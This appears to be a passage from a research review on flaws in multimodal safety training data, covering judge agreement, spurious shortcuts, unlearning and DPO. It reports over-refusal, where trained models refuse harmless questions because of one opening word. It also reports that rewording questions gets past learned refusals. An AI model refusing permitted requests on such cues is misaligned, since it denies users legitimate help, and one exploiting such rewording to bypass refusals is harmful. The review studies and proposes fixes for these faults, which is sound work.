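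Kohli tested nine models from seven families on text questions that 100 people had each answered. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 would mean that knowing one judge's mistakes says nothing about the other's. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, three judges are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.39), or about 1.7.

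To see the effect on labels, suppose the three judges give the same verdict, right or wrong, on 39% of pairs and judge the rest independently. This produces a correlation of 0.39. The majority is then right with probability

$$0.39 \times 0.80 + 0.61 \times 0.896 \approx 0.859$$

Taking a majority vote of the three judges raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, instead of the 90% that independent judges would reach. Unanimous votes are also less reliable, because all three judges are wrong together on 8.3% of pairs, compared with 0.8% if they were independent.

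Kohli's panel did worse than this calculation suggests. On one set of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On another, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and the best judge 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, because the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more alike, and more sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one with independent judges.

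Agreement between models can be a misleading sign of accuracy with images too. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the VLMs agreed with each other (kappa 0.55) much more than with people. The best VLM had a kappa of 0.30 with the human majority, and the majority vote of three VLMs had only 0.15.

Finding the best single judge requires some human labels. A few hundred would be enough to compare candidates and estimate how correlated their errors are. Clear written criteria help human annotators too. When Yasunaga and colleagues told annotators to look only for major errors and omissions, the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

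### Testing a dataset by training a judge on it

Agreement with people measures whether a dataset's labels are right, but a model may still learn little from correctly labeled data. In *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2025) propose measuring usefulness directly. They fine-tune copies of the same small VLM on equal amounts of data from different datasets to classify requests or answers as safe or unsafe, then test each copy on datasets it hasn't seen.

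They use this measure to evaluate their own dataset, RMS, which has 35,610 image-text pairs. In each pair, the image and text are harmless alone but risky together, as with a picture of a bookshop and a text about heating. To find these risks, they used Gemini 1.5 Flash to look for hidden dangers in 10,000 everyday photographs, then searched for more images of the same kinds of scene.

Every image-text pair has a safe and an unsafe answer, labelled according to how each was generated. For the unsafe answer, Gemini received only the text and an instruction to act as a supportive friend, so nothing in its input called for a refusal. For the safe answer, it received the image, the text and a description of the risk. Another VLM, InternVL2.5-78B, filtered the results. People checked 500 samples and accepted all of them.

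The table shows the accuracy of judges trained on three datasets. Ch³Ef and VLGuard are older safety datasets, and MSSBench is the test set from *Multimodal Situational Safety*.

| Training data | Ch³Ef | VLGuard | SIUO | MSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ch³Ef | – | 6.0 | 13.2 | 37.0 |
| VLGuard | 22.2 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 33.2 |
| RMS | 29.6 | 26.3 | 21.6 | 30.3 |

RMS did best on three of the four tests, but every score is below the 50% expected from random guessing, possibly because the judge often failed to give a valid answer. Before fine-tuning, the same VLM scored 10.0% on safe answers and 23.1% on unsafe ones from RMS. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 100% on one of these, so the model must often have given the wrong verdict or none at all. The scores may therefore partly reflect how well each dataset teaches the model to reply with "Safe" or "Unsafe".

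On 500 manually checked RMS samples, GPT-4o recognised 97.2% of the safe answers but only 55.1% of the unsafe ones, and Qwen2-VL-72B recognised only 42.3% of the unsafe ones. Safe answers are easy to recognise because they mention the danger. To recognise an unsafe answer, the judge has to notice a danger that the text doesn't mention, and a labeller of image-dependent pairs has to do the same.

Two models, InternVL2.5-78B (93.4%) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (91.7%), did much better on the unsafe answers. These models filtered and wrote the data, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would do on other data.

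The VisionPrefer paper had already reported a sounder test of this kind, though for general preferences. It trained a reward model on GPT-4V's labels and tested it on three human-labelled datasets, where guessing would score 50%. The model's average accuracy was 70.5%, against 71.3% for the best reward model trained on human labels. A similar test for safety could train one judge on each of SPA-VL, BeaverTails-V and ContraSafe-VL, using equal amounts of data, and score them all on human-labelled pairs. If a model labelled the test pairs, a judge could score well by repeating that model's mistakes.

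## What models learn from flaws in the pairs

A model can learn the wrong rule even if every label in its training data is right. If most of the dangerous questions happen to begin with the same word, a model can fit the data by refusing any question that begins with that word. In a spurious correlation like this one, a feature is linked to the label in the training data but has nothing to do with why the label is right. A model that relies on it will fail when users phrase their questions differently.

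### Question words that predict a refusal

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found this fault in VLGuard, which trains VLMs to imitate good answers. One common question word opens over 80% of VLGuard's safe questions, which the model learns to answer. The word "share" opens only unsafe questions, which the model learns to refuse.

The researchers then reworded test questions to begin with the word typical of the opposite group, without changing their meaning. They reworded each unsafe question three ways and counted a harmful answer to any of the three as a failure. They reworded each safe question once. The table shows percentages for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The last two rows are for unlearning, the remedy the researchers propose.

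| Training | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, reworded | Needless refusals, original wording | Needless refusals, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Imitation of VLGuard answers | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

The needless refusals are the clearest evidence that models learn from flaws in the pairs. Changing a single word made the trained model refuse nearly every harmless question, while the word had no effect on the untrained model.

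The rise in harmful answers is partly due to the three attempts. With one rewording, the trained model gave harmful answers to 24.7% of the unsafe questions, compared with 74.4% for the untrained model. The training therefore still protected the model considerably, and "mirage" is a slightly strong word for it. But paraphrases without the telltale word had little effect, so the word seems to matter. When the researchers hid that word from the trained model, it was more likely to refuse unsafe questions.

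Adding noise or blur to the picture, or altering its colours, changed the trained model's results by less than one percentage point. These edits leave the picture's content intact, so they don't show how the model would respond to a different scene.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers one reason why models may rely on words. In the layers most involved in refusing, harmful words received 16.23% of the model's attention to the text, while harmful parts of the picture received 2.98% of its attention to the picture. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because a picture usually takes up many more tokens than a question.

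### Unlearning in place of refusals

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data or knowledge from a trained model. Chen, Yao and colleagues argue that it avoids the shortcut because training never pairs an unsafe question with a refusal. They adapted two unlearning methods from language models.

NPO (negative preference optimization) is roughly DPO without the preferred half. Its loss is

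$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the log-ratio of the unsafe question. The loss falls as the model gives the question a lower probability than the reference model does. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's internal activations instead. When the input is an unsafe question with a harmful answer, training pushes the activations in a few layers towards a random vector, so the model can no longer process the material properly. Both methods also train on ordinary data to preserve the model's other abilities.

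Both greatly reduced the effect of rewording. Accuracy on four ordinary question-answering tests fell by only about one point on average. With a random tenth of the safety data, RMU still did better than imitation on reworded questions, with 22.1% harmful answers and 2.0% needless refusals.

After RMU, though, the model refused only 4.8% of the unsafe questions and gave an irrelevant reply to 94.0%. This makes the low rate of needless refusals hard to interpret, because the test counts only refusals. It would miss any irrelevant replies to harmless questions that begin with "share". The ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss them too, unless their questions began the same way.

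The safety figures may also be too favourable. A VLM judged whether each reply was relevant, and it was told to classify vague or poorly written replies as irrelevant. A harmful but poorly written reply could therefore be counted as safe, and a model with scrambled activations is likely to write poorly.

Chen, Yao and colleagues describe unlearning as label-free, but a developer still has to sort the questions into safe and unsafe, and the questions' opening words correlate with that sorting. This may be why rewording the questions raised needless refusals from 1.3% to 7.6% even after unlearning with RMU. Writing each kind of question with a wider range of openings would address the flaw in the data itself. The researchers didn't compare unlearning with this simpler remedy.

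### The same fault after preference training

*Safety Mirage* mostly studies imitation, but its appendix reports tests of a LLaVA-1.5 model that Zhang and colleagues had trained with PPO on SPA-VL's preference pairs. Rewording prompts once raised the rate of harmful answers from about 12% to nearly 30%, and rewording them repeatedly raised it above 60%. A different change to the opening word raised the rate of needless refusals from 39% to 79%.

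The word that caused these refusals also led the VLGuard model to give harmful answers. Its effect therefore depends on the training data, so a developer can't solve the problem with a fixed list of suspicious words. The word that increased harmful answers is rare in SPA-VL, so Chen, Yao and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar opening weakens the learned refusal. The mechanism in VLGuard was different, since the word was common there and appeared with compliant answers.

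The 39% refusal rate is also worrying because LLaVA-1.5 without this training refused only about 15% of the same harmless questions. SPA-VL's own tests had not established how much over-refusal its training causes.

A question's wording can indicate whether the winning answer in a preference pair was a refusal, even though both answers respond to the same question and the wording alone can't show which one won. If refusals usually win when questions start with one word and helpful answers usually win when they start with another, DPO or PPO can teach the model to use the opening word as a cue for whether to refuse.

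Answers have telltale features too. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied text pairs in which one model wrote every chosen answer and a smaller model wrote every rejected one. Suppose a stylistic feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and $p_r$ of the rejected ones. If the models write independently, a classifier that sees only this feature picks the chosen answer with accuracy

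$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 90% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones have lists, picking the answer with a list, and guessing when both or neither has one, gives 80% accuracy even if lists have nothing to do with quality. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this.

Real pairs came close to the worst case. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to mathematics questions using only formatting, not length. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. A small model trained on such data, with two models supplying all the answers, lost 0.1 points, whereas it gained 4.8 points on average from pairs that many models wrote and a judge labelled.

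In SaFeR-ToolKit, Gemini wrote all the chosen traces and a small Qwen model wrote all the rejected ones. Much of what DPO learned from those pairs could have been the difference between the two models' styles, which may help explain why DPO added so little to safety.

Drawing answers from more models helps somewhat. Curci and colleagues used answers from nine models and ranked them by benchmark scores, without a judge. The average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for one trained model and from 0.6 to 1.5 for another, but one of the four trained models didn't improve. They did not vary style by itself, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect.

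### Does DPO make shortcuts worse?

In theory, DPO learns shortcuts whenever the data contain them. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. In the first, the chosen answers have more of an irrelevant feature on average, such as length. The second can happen even if the average difference is zero. If chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones when they are much safer, and shorter when they are only slightly safer, length still carries information about safety, and the model learns to use it.

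*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) goes further and argues that each training step increases the model's reliance on such a feature. But its argument is about recommender systems and doesn't show that DPO is worse than imitation.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) made that comparison directly in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They planted irrelevant patterns, such as a date in every correct answer, in either 10% or 90% of the training data. They then trained Llama models of three sizes with imitation, DPO and a related preference method.

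On questions about a document, imitation often scored 40% to 48%, while the preference methods scored 30% to 34%. The preference methods did better on arithmetic problems. Planting the pattern in more of the data didn't always lower scores and sometimes raised them slightly. Some of the differences between methods were already present when only 10% of the data had the pattern, so they may reflect how well each method teaches the task more than how well it resists shortcuts. The tests used only text and did not cover safety, so they don't show whether DPO would reduce or worsen the fault in VLGuard.

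One remedy works with DPO's ordinary loss. A developer adds ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature, and lets each answer win half the time. If $m$ is the scaled difference between the two log-ratios, the average loss on a tie is

$$-\frac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\right]$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when $m = 0$ and the model has no preference. If the model favours the longer of two equally good refusals by a margin of 2, the loss is 1.13.

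A model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores the two responses equally. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains on the ordinary pairs first, then keeps the ties where the model's scores differ most. In experiments, including some with language models, these ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ties did. Ties are better suited to reducing reliance on length and style than on opening words, because a refusal and a helpful answer to the same question are rarely equally good.

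### Flaws in generated images

Preference pairs for image generators usually contain two generated images, and the preferred one may still be bad. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) show that some preferred images in Pick-a-Pic v2, a large human-labelled dataset, have distorted details and unnatural colours. They also found that training on such pairs often made a model's images smoother, with less texture. A reinforcement learning method that used a reward model raised preference scores but made the images more uniform in style.

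To test an alternative, they used professional photographs as the preferred images. To make each rejected image, an old image generator redrew the photograph's most eye-catching region, usually making it worse. The model being trained first learned to favour real photographs over its own images, then trained with DPO on 512 pairs of original and redrawn photographs.

Training with the photographs raised the score of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3, a model of human preferences, from 10.0 to 12.8. It also raised a separate measure of image quality from 4.09 to 4.26. Ordinary DPO on 851,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs raised the HPSv3 score only to 10.8 and lowered image quality to 3.96.

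Popular AI-generated images did better than photographs when the researchers put them through the same two stages with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They raised the HPSv3 score from 6.0 to 8.7, compared with 7.3 for photographs, and every other measure was better too. Without the first stage, the pairs raised the score only to 6.1. Careful selection of the preferred images and the extra training stage seem to matter more than whether the images are photographs.

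LiVO, CoProV2 and Sage contain only generated images. If both images in a pair come from the same generator, a flaw such as malformed hands should be about equally common in both, so DPO is unlikely to reinforce it. The risk is greater when only one image goes through an extra step. Ruan and colleagues always rework the harmful image to get the safe one, so any traces of reworking appear only in the preferred image, and a generator could learn to reproduce them. ContraSafe-VL avoids a similar problem by editing harmful images into safe ones and safe images into harmful ones.

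### Conflicting and trivial image preferences

One image in a pair can be more beautiful while the other follows the prompt better. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, scored the Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs with five automatic measures, and the same image scored higher on all five in only 20.79% of pairs. If each measure picked an image at random, all five would agree in 6.25% of pairs. Many pairs therefore give a model conflicting signals about what to improve. The disagreement doesn't mean that the human label is wrong, because the measures assess different qualities.

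Their remedy, Poly-DPO, changes how much each pair affects training. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of $1-p$. Poly-DPO uses $(1-p)(1+\alpha p)$, where $\alpha$ is a setting that the developer chooses. The best value for Pick-a-Pic v2 was 8:

| Probability of the labelled winner | Weight in DPO | Weight in Poly-DPO |
|---|---|---|
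| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

Poly-DPO gives the most weight to uncertain pairs. It also cuts the ratio between the weights in the top and bottom rows from 19 to about 3, which should limit the damage from swapped labels. On GenEval, which measures how well images follow their prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 42.3 before training, 43.0 after ordinary DPO and 49.9 after Poly-DPO.

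Pairs can also be too easy. When Li, Wu and colleagues matched each winning image with a random losing image from another pair, the model trained with ordinary DPO quickly became overconfident and learned to reproduce the winners instead of the differences that mattered. A negative $\alpha$, which reduces the weight of pairs the model already ranks confidently, helped. CoProV2's pairs may have a similar weakness, because a picture of a murder and a picture of a kiss are easy to tell apart.

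The researchers also built a dataset of one million image pairs, using newer generators and several VLMs to filter and label the images. The best $\alpha$ for this dataset was close to zero, so ordinary DPO was enough. They attribute this to the quality of the data, but the images also had a higher resolution and the model had first learned to imitate the winning images, so the effect of filtering is unclear. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, imitation raised the GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.80, and training on the pairs added only another 0.03. The dataset has no safety category.

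### Checks before training

A dataset builder can check for many of these faults with little effort. *UNMASK* (2026) defines a data artefact as an attribute that changes the probability of a label. To check question wording, the builder can compare how often the chosen answer is a refusal for different opening words. If 40% of all chosen answers are refusals, but the rate is 95% for questions that begin with "share", the builder should reword some of the questions. The check should use only words that carry no information about danger, because a word like "bomb" ought to predict a refusal.

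The builder can check for length bias by counting how often the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. It was longer in 55% of pairs in the baseline data used by Curci and colleagues, which was built with many models and a judge. The figure rose to between 81% and 87% when two Qwen or two Gemma models wrote all the answers. Each category of harm should be counted separately, since opposite biases can cancel out. For example, if the chosen answer is longer in 80% of finance pairs and 20% of hacking pairs, and the two categories are the same size, the overall rate is 50%, but a model can still learn to favor long answers about finance and short ones about hacking.

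A classifier given only formatting can reveal differences in style. For images, it could use brightness, colour and sharpness to show whether CoProV2's aligned images are simply more cheerful. For text, the test is more informative on pairs where both answers are refusals or both are helpful, because refusals naturally look different from helpful answers.

The builder can test whether the images matter by training a reward model without them. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that reward models trained on images and text did about as well without the images on data like their training data, but that text-only shortcuts failed on other datasets. Collecting ratings with and without each image, as Wu and colleagues did, takes fewer resources because it requires no training.

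A model won't necessarily use a correlation in the data, so *UNMASK* adds a second step that tests whether the trained model relies on the attribute. A builder could train a small VLM on a sample of the pairs, ask it a few hundred safe and unsafe questions in several wordings, and see whether the refusal rate changes with the opening word.
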